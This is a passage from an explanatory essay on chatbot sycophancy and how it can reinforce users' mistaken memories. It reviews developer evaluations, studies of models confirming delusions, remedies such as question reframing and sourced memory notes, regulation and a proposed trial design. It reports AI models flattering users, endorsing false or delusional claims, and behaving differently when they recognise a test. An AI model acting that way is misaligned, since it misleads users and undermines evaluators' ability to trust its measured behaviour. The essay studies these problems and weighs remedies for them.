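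OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. They included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored notes and recent data, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI also noticed that stored notes made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so generally.

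The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

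The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. People who approve of answers that agree with them during training will probably approve of them in a test too. An independent check would have to measure something other than approval, such as whether the answer was right.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination or personality, even if users liked the new version. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. That should help when flattery becomes tiresome or bad advice goes wrong. It would not help the woman who saw the van, because she may be just as satisfied a year later if the insurer accepts that the light was red.

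Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer an optional mode trained on what happens to users later, such as whether they regret a decision. They accept that this is difficult. Such outcomes appear late and are hard to observe, while ratings come immediately and in huge numbers, so training tends to follow the ratings. To reward accurate recollection, a developer would also need a record of the event.

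### How developers test for sycophancy now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes about 4,100 sessions in which one language model tests another. The testing model receives one of about 2,100 scenarios, plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A third model then scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, "character drift" (the loss of good traits during very long interactions) and "wet blanket" (a discouraging or moralising tone).

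Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than Anthropic's earlier models, but it did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth and on the "wet blanket" measure. This is a reason to measure both sycophancy and warmth, although reducing sycophancy may not have been what made the model colder, because many other things changed between the two models.

These scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often a problem occurs in real use. Every transcript gets a score for nearly every quality, even those that could hardly appear in it, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. The scoring model was Mythos 5, which may share some blind spots with its successor. Anthropic also acknowledges limited coverage of very long interactions, where the loop would have the most time to develop.

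Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that, in 43% of its audit transcripts, it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

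Studying real conversations avoids that problem. Anthropic's own analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these subjects as exceptions, so an average across all subjects would have hidden these rates. On both subjects, the chatbot often has only the user's account to go on, as it does with the traffic light.

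Other developers' tests are harder to compare with these. In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its checks on GPT-5 to include tests for unhealthy emotional attachment and mental health. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni use a simpler method that would work for any model. They ask a neutral question, then ask it again with an authority asserting a false answer. Since the rest of the question stays the same, they can attribute a drop in accuracy to the assertion. But each test covers only a single question, and a chatbot that resists one false assertion may still accept one after fifty messages.

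Developers and researchers usually test a model through an API, which lets software send it messages directly. In tests of longer conversations, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between results from the API and results from the ordinary chat window. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though substantial problems remained. Conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour also differed widely in how it developed from turn to turn. For the loop, a chatbot that starts well and gets steadily worse is much more worrying than one that agrees at first and then recovers, so developers should publish results for each turn as well as the average.

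The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined emotionally supportive replies from six models to a simulated user. When the user was deluded, 73% to 81% of the supportive replies from open-source models also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was distressed but not deluded. For the two commercial models, the figure was below 5% in both cases. This is good evidence that a chatbot can comfort people without endorsing their beliefs, but not all commercial models do so. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not.

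Any of these tests could miss the red light, because a reply can accept it without flattery or delusion. To catch this, a test would need to include claims that only the user could know, and fail any reply that treats one as established.

### Changing the instructions

Giving a chatbot new instructions costs much less than retraining it, and researchers can test the instructions on simulated users first. If an instruction cut the confirmation of delusional beliefs by three-quarters in such a test, a chatbot that had confirmed a delusion in 30 of every 100 replies would now do so in about eight.

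Even a result that good with simulated users wouldn't show whether real people would believe the false idea less afterwards. Real people might also argue, rephrase the claim until the chatbot accepts it, or switch to a more agreeable product. Switching is a serious possibility, given how many people preferred the agreeable chatbot in earlier trials.

The wording of an instruction matters most when the chatbot cannot check the claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two example instructions that researchers use for comparison. The gentler one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to point out mistakes politely. The more forceful one tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, state uncertainty directly, and not change its answer "merely because the user pushes back".

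In the red light case, the instruction to state uncertainty is the most useful part, because the chatbot cannot judge whether the claim is correct. The instruction about pushback could do harm. If the woman later remembers that the light was amber, her objection is the only new evidence, and the chatbot should accept that her account has changed. A better rule would distinguish disputes about public facts, where repeating a claim adds no evidence, from corrections to the user's own testimony.

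Instructions may also lose their effect. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) intervened in conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs, for example by telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest. The model then challenged the user's claims, but went back to affirming them within a few turns once the user returned to the subject. It had the knowledge to criticise the claims, because it did so correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation.

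Luthra suspects that the model was following its own earlier replies. That would fit the delusion logs, in which chatbots' messages strongly influenced their own later ones, but Luthra did not test it, and most of the interventions involved only Claude Haiku 5.5. If the explanation is right, a developer could have the chatbot assess an important claim in a fresh conversation before replying. This would take more time and money, and the assessment could be wrong if the fresh conversation left out something relevant, such as that the user was writing a novel.

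Another remedy is to turn the user's assertion into a question. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the models became. Asking a model to convert a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than asking it not to be sycophantic did.

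The conversion has to remove the assumption as well as add a question mark, as the van example shows:

| Version | What a direct answer would cover |
|---|---|
| "The van ran a red light, so the driver was at fault." | Why running a red light puts a driver at fault |
| "Did the van run a red light?" | Only that the chatbot cannot know, with red still the only colour mentioned |
| "How does the colour of the light affect who was at fault?" | What follows if it was red, amber or green |

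The last version helps her with the claim without assuming the colour. The chatbot needs no more knowledge to write it than to write the first one, since it covers what the law says rather than what happened. It resembles ChatCharlie's neutral questions, except that the chatbot rewrites the user's words instead of choosing its own.

This won't always be easy, because later questions often leave the assumption unstated and the chatbot would have to look back through the conversation to find it. Users may also tire of answers that always begin with several possibilities, so a sensible product would do this only for details that affect the outcome.

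### Recording where a note came from

A more careful reply does little good if the product then saves a note that the van ran a red light. The simulated conversations with commercial memory products showed that a note can keep the user's claim but lose the chatbot's correction. The remedy is to store each detail with its source.

| Part of the note | Ordinary note | Note with its source |
|---|---|---|
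| Detail | User saw a van run a red light | User wrote that the light was red |
| Who supplied it | Missing | The user, a week after the accident |
| Doubts or corrections | Missing | The chatbot replied that it could not know the colour |
| Other evidence | Missing | None |

The right-hand note could weaken two links in the loop. It gives the chatbot a reason to write "you told me the light was red" in a later answer instead of presenting the colour as a fact. It also reminds the woman where the detail came from, which is what people misjudge in a source-monitoring error. When simulated users withdrew a misconception, the notes misled models far less often, which gives some reason to expect that recording doubts would also help. But this is an inference, because the experiments on notes measured models' answers, not whether people recognised their own remarks.

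Longer notes take up more of the model's context, the text it can consider at one time, and a model with a lot of text to process may still ignore the relevant column. Keeping the user's exact words and the date also means storing more personal information. A company could limit this by recording sources only for claims about events, health, money or other people, where a mistake is most likely to do harm.

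Users should also be able to inspect, correct and delete notes. This works well when the chatbot has misinterpreted a request, as when ChatGPT recorded that someone who had asked for bands like Nirvana was a Nirvana fan, but badly when a note accurately records the user's own mistake. If the woman opened the settings and read that she had seen a van run a red light, she would probably think the note was correct, and reading it would expose her to the error again.

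A product could instead ask for approval before saving anything, but "Shall I remember that the van ran a red light?" is itself a leading question. "Shall I save what you told me about the light?" avoids this. ChatGPT saved nearly all its notes without being asked, so many users may not know there are any notes to inspect. Some kind of prompt is therefore probably necessary.

A correction must reach every source the chatbot can consult. If she changes the note to amber but the product also searches old conversations, it can still retrieve her earlier claim that the light was red. The correction should therefore stay attached to that claim, so that the chatbot finds both together. Deleting the old claim would be simpler, but it would remove the evidence that her account had changed, which an insurer or court might need.

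### What warnings can do

The second link depends on the user, and psychologists have spent decades testing ways to protect memory from misinformation. A warning can come before the false information, so that people read it more critically, or afterwards, so that they think harder about where a remembered detail came from. Karanian and colleagues (2020) tested both in *Protecting memory from misinformation*. People watched a silent film of a crime and later heard an account of it with some wrong details. Those warned that the account might be unreliable, either before or after hearing it, were less misled than those who got no warning.

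*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) pooled experiments on warnings given after the misinformation. On average, a warning reduced the effect to less than half its original size, which supports the view that the original memory often survives alongside the false one. But a warning cannot recover what a person never noticed. Lindsay's participants also reported some suggested details as things they had seen, even after he told them that the text was wrong.

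Most of these warnings were about a particular text that the experimenters knew to be false. A chatbot's usual notice that it can make mistakes is much vaguer, and people see it so often that they may stop reading it. It also warns about the chatbot's mistakes, whereas the woman with the insurance claim supplied the mistake herself. It would be more useful to put a note beside the light's colour in her draft, explaining that this detail came only from her own message. The chatbot could add the note without evidence that the light was amber, because the note would be true whatever the colour was.

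Warnings can also make people too sceptical. In the simulated conversations about vaccines, users who expected flattery avoided many false beliefs but often failed to learn the truth. A notice beside every sentence would probably cause the same general doubt or lead readers to ignore notices, which is another reason to keep them for details that matter.

An account written before the first conversation would give better protection. Early recall strengthens the memory, and people who had stated their certainty before receiving feedback were somewhat less affected by it. Writing also leaves a record that neither the chatbot nor later conversations can alter. The woman would have had to write her account on the day of the accident, though, because one written a week later would have included the red light.

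Many users have devised their own checks. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users put the same question to another chatbot or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Others pretended to be someone else, or tested ChatGPT with an idea they knew was bad.

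These are good ways to find out that a chatbot is agreeable, and comparing products helped Allan Brooks stop believing his theory about mathematics. They are less useful for checking a memory of a private event. If the woman tells three chatbots that the light was red and all three accept it, her own memory is still the only evidence. She would learn more from another person at the junction or from a driver's dashcam.

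### When the user is right

A chatbot that questions everything could damage accurate memories. People sometimes abandon correct answers when an interviewer implies the answers are wrong. In the robbery experiment, one participant came to report a tattoo after GPT-4 objected to a correct answer. Because most of what people report about an event is true, most of the chatbot's challenges would be to accurate memories.

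In the ChatCharlie experiment, witnesses who gave no early account were correct on about 85% of the details they reported a week later. Suppose a chatbot casts doubt on 100 such details, and people drop one in five of them, whether true or false.

| | Correct details | Wrong details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Dropped | 17 | 3 | |
| After | 68 | 12 | 85% |

The witnesses would lose 17 true details to get rid of three false ones, and their accounts would be no more accurate. Doubt improves accuracy only if people give up false details more readily than true ones. A chatbot that can check a claim may be able to direct doubt at the false details, but it can't do this if it has no information about the event.

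For this reason, "I can't know what colour it was" is a better reply than "Are you sure it was red?", which suggests that the user may have made a mistake. If the detail matters, the chatbot can ask her once to describe the lights in her own words, then accept the answer as her account. Repeating the question would put pressure on her even if each version was neutral.

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) observes that when ChatGPT reframes a user's account, it may challenge a harmful belief, but it may also invalidate something the person really lived through. Someone describing abuse, for example, may already have heard many people deny it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation from chatbots, and they argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

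Comfort and accuracy conflict less than this suggests, though, since a chatbot can take someone's distress seriously without claiming to know what happened.

Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose how much the chatbot challenges them, for instance by choosing between a "concierge" that carries out requests and a "coach" that questions them. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's judgement and would make disagreement less surprising. But a person whose mistake feels like a clear memory has no reason to choose the coach, so the default setting should also avoid treating unverified details as settled.

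### Letters, lawsuits and laws

Companies may not make these changes on their own, since users like chatbots that agree with them and careful notes cost money. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They called for safety tests before release, independent audits whose results outsiders could publish without a company's approval, and notices to users who had been exposed to such harmful outputs.

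Of these demands, notification is the most relevant to the loop. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, later replies improved, but withdrawing a model does not alone correct what people already believe or what their stored notes contain. A specific notice about an earlier answer would warn users after they had seen misinformation, and the memory experiments suggest that such warnings can work. To send one, a company would have to examine private messages to identify the affected conversations.

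The letter had no legal force, but lawsuits followed. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states. The suits concern severe harm, so a victory for the states might do little about small errors of memory.

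Existing laws mostly address sycophancy indirectly. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither requirement affects how a chatbot responds to a mistaken recollection. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that accepts a claim about a traffic light would be very unlikely to meet that test.

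A law against sycophancy would need to define it, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term covers agreeing with false claims, praising people too much and withholding criticism. A company could make its chatbot praise users less and announce that it was less sycophantic, even if it still accepted false premises. Lawmakers would do better to name the behaviour they want tested and require companies to publish the results.

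Some proposals go further and would have companies monitor conversations for harm as it happens. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the researchers behind the delusion logs suggest filters to flag potentially harmful conversations, along with public standards for flagging them, though they accept that privacy concerns may prevent this. Constant monitoring might be justified if it prevents a suicide, but it is much harder to justify for ordinary mistakes. Recording the source of a note would deal with those without anyone reading the conversation.

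### The missing trial

None of the experiments described so far followed one mistake through all four links. A trial could do this if it began with a real event that researchers had recorded, lasted several weeks and let people write their own questions. It might run as follows:

1. Participants witness a staged but harmless event, such as a mix-up over a parcel at a shop counter, while cameras record it. The event includes details that people in a pilot study often got wrong.
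2. Researchers randomly assign each person to a neutral, default or agreeable chatbot, with stored notes either on or off. This makes six groups.
3. For four weeks, participants use the chatbot to prepare a complaint, answer letters from the shop and complete a claim form. These tasks give them a reason to return to the same event.
4. The software saves every message and every note. Coders who cannot see the chatbot's replies mark the user messages that take a wrong detail for granted.
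5. An interviewer who does not know which chatbot each person used asks for a free account, then asks about particular details. For each one, participants report separately what they remember, what they believe, how sure they are and where they think it came from.
6. Participants watch the recording, so that nobody leaves with an error the researchers could have corrected.

The neutral chatbot would have to treat unverified details as uncertain, not just omit praise. The default chatbot would be an ordinary product, and the researchers would measure its behaviour without changing it. The agreeable chatbot would accept the user's account without adding false details, because the robbery experiment could not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of GPT-4's additions. All three should write replies of similar length.

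Repeated tests could distort the results, because the questions may plant details, as they probably did in the robbery experiment's control group. To avoid this, the researchers could give the memory questions to a different quarter of the participants each week and test everyone else only at the end. They should also randomly assign half the participants to write an account on the first day, to show how much an early record protects memory from the chatbot's influence.

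The weekly results would help show whether the loop dies out. Suppose agreement has added an average of 0.20 wrong details after one week, 0.30 after two and 0.35 after three. Each increase is half the one before, so the total would level off at 0.40. If the figures were 0.20, 0.38 and 0.54 instead, each increase would be about nine-tenths of the one before, and the total would level off near 2.0. The messages would show whether the questions had changed too. If people in the agreeable group remembered no more wrong details than other participants but asked questions that assumed more of them, the chatbot would have affected how they worded their questions without changing their memories.

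Leaving stored notes on for only half the participants tests the fourth link. If an error keeps appearing in the answers only when notes are on, it must depend on them. The researchers could then compare the notes with the messages to find out whether the product saved the user's mistake, introduced a new one or dropped a correction.

### How many people it would need

The robbery experiment gives a starting point for choosing the size of such a trial. People who used its generative chatbot had an average of 1.82 false memories, compared with 1.34 for those who used the scripted one, a difference (*d*) of 0.48. The standard deviation (*s*) in the two groups was about 1.26.

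Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *s* at 1.26 and *d* at 0.48, the formula gives about 110 people per group. The original experiment had 50 per group. If the true effect is 0.48, an experiment of that size would detect it a little less than half the time.

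Planning for the full 0.48 would be unwise. A statistically significant estimate from a small experiment is more likely to be too high than too low, because lower estimates would often have missed the threshold. The chatbot in that experiment also had instructions to reinforce errors and claimed to know what the evidence showed. Half that effect, 0.24, seems a safer assumption. Because the formula squares *d*, halving it quadruples the number of people needed, to about 430 per group.

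Testing whether stored notes change the effect of agreement requires twice as many people per group to detect a change of the same size. The test compares the effect with notes on to the effect with notes off, and each estimate adds its own uncertainty.

| What the trial should detect | Size in false memories | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the chatbot's feedback | 0.48 | About 110 |
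| Half that effect | 0.24 | About 430 |
| Change in the effect when notes are on | 0.48 | About 220 |
| Half that change | 0.24 | About 870 |

With 430 people in each of the six groups, 2,580 people would need to complete the trial. If 15% dropped out, it would have to start with about 3,000. Combining the groups with and without notes would let the same trial detect a smaller overall difference between two chatbots, but not one as small as the difference in the last row of the table. Correcting for comparisons among all three chatbots would raise the required number of people by about a third.

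These figures are only a guide, because the standard deviation comes from five planted details in one film. People in the new trial would make different errors, and some might make none for the chatbot to confirm. A pilot study should measure how many wrong details people bring to their first conversation before the researchers choose a sample size. A trial on this scale would be expensive but feasible, since Velez and colleagues kept 3,160 people in a field experiment with their own chatbot for eight weeks.
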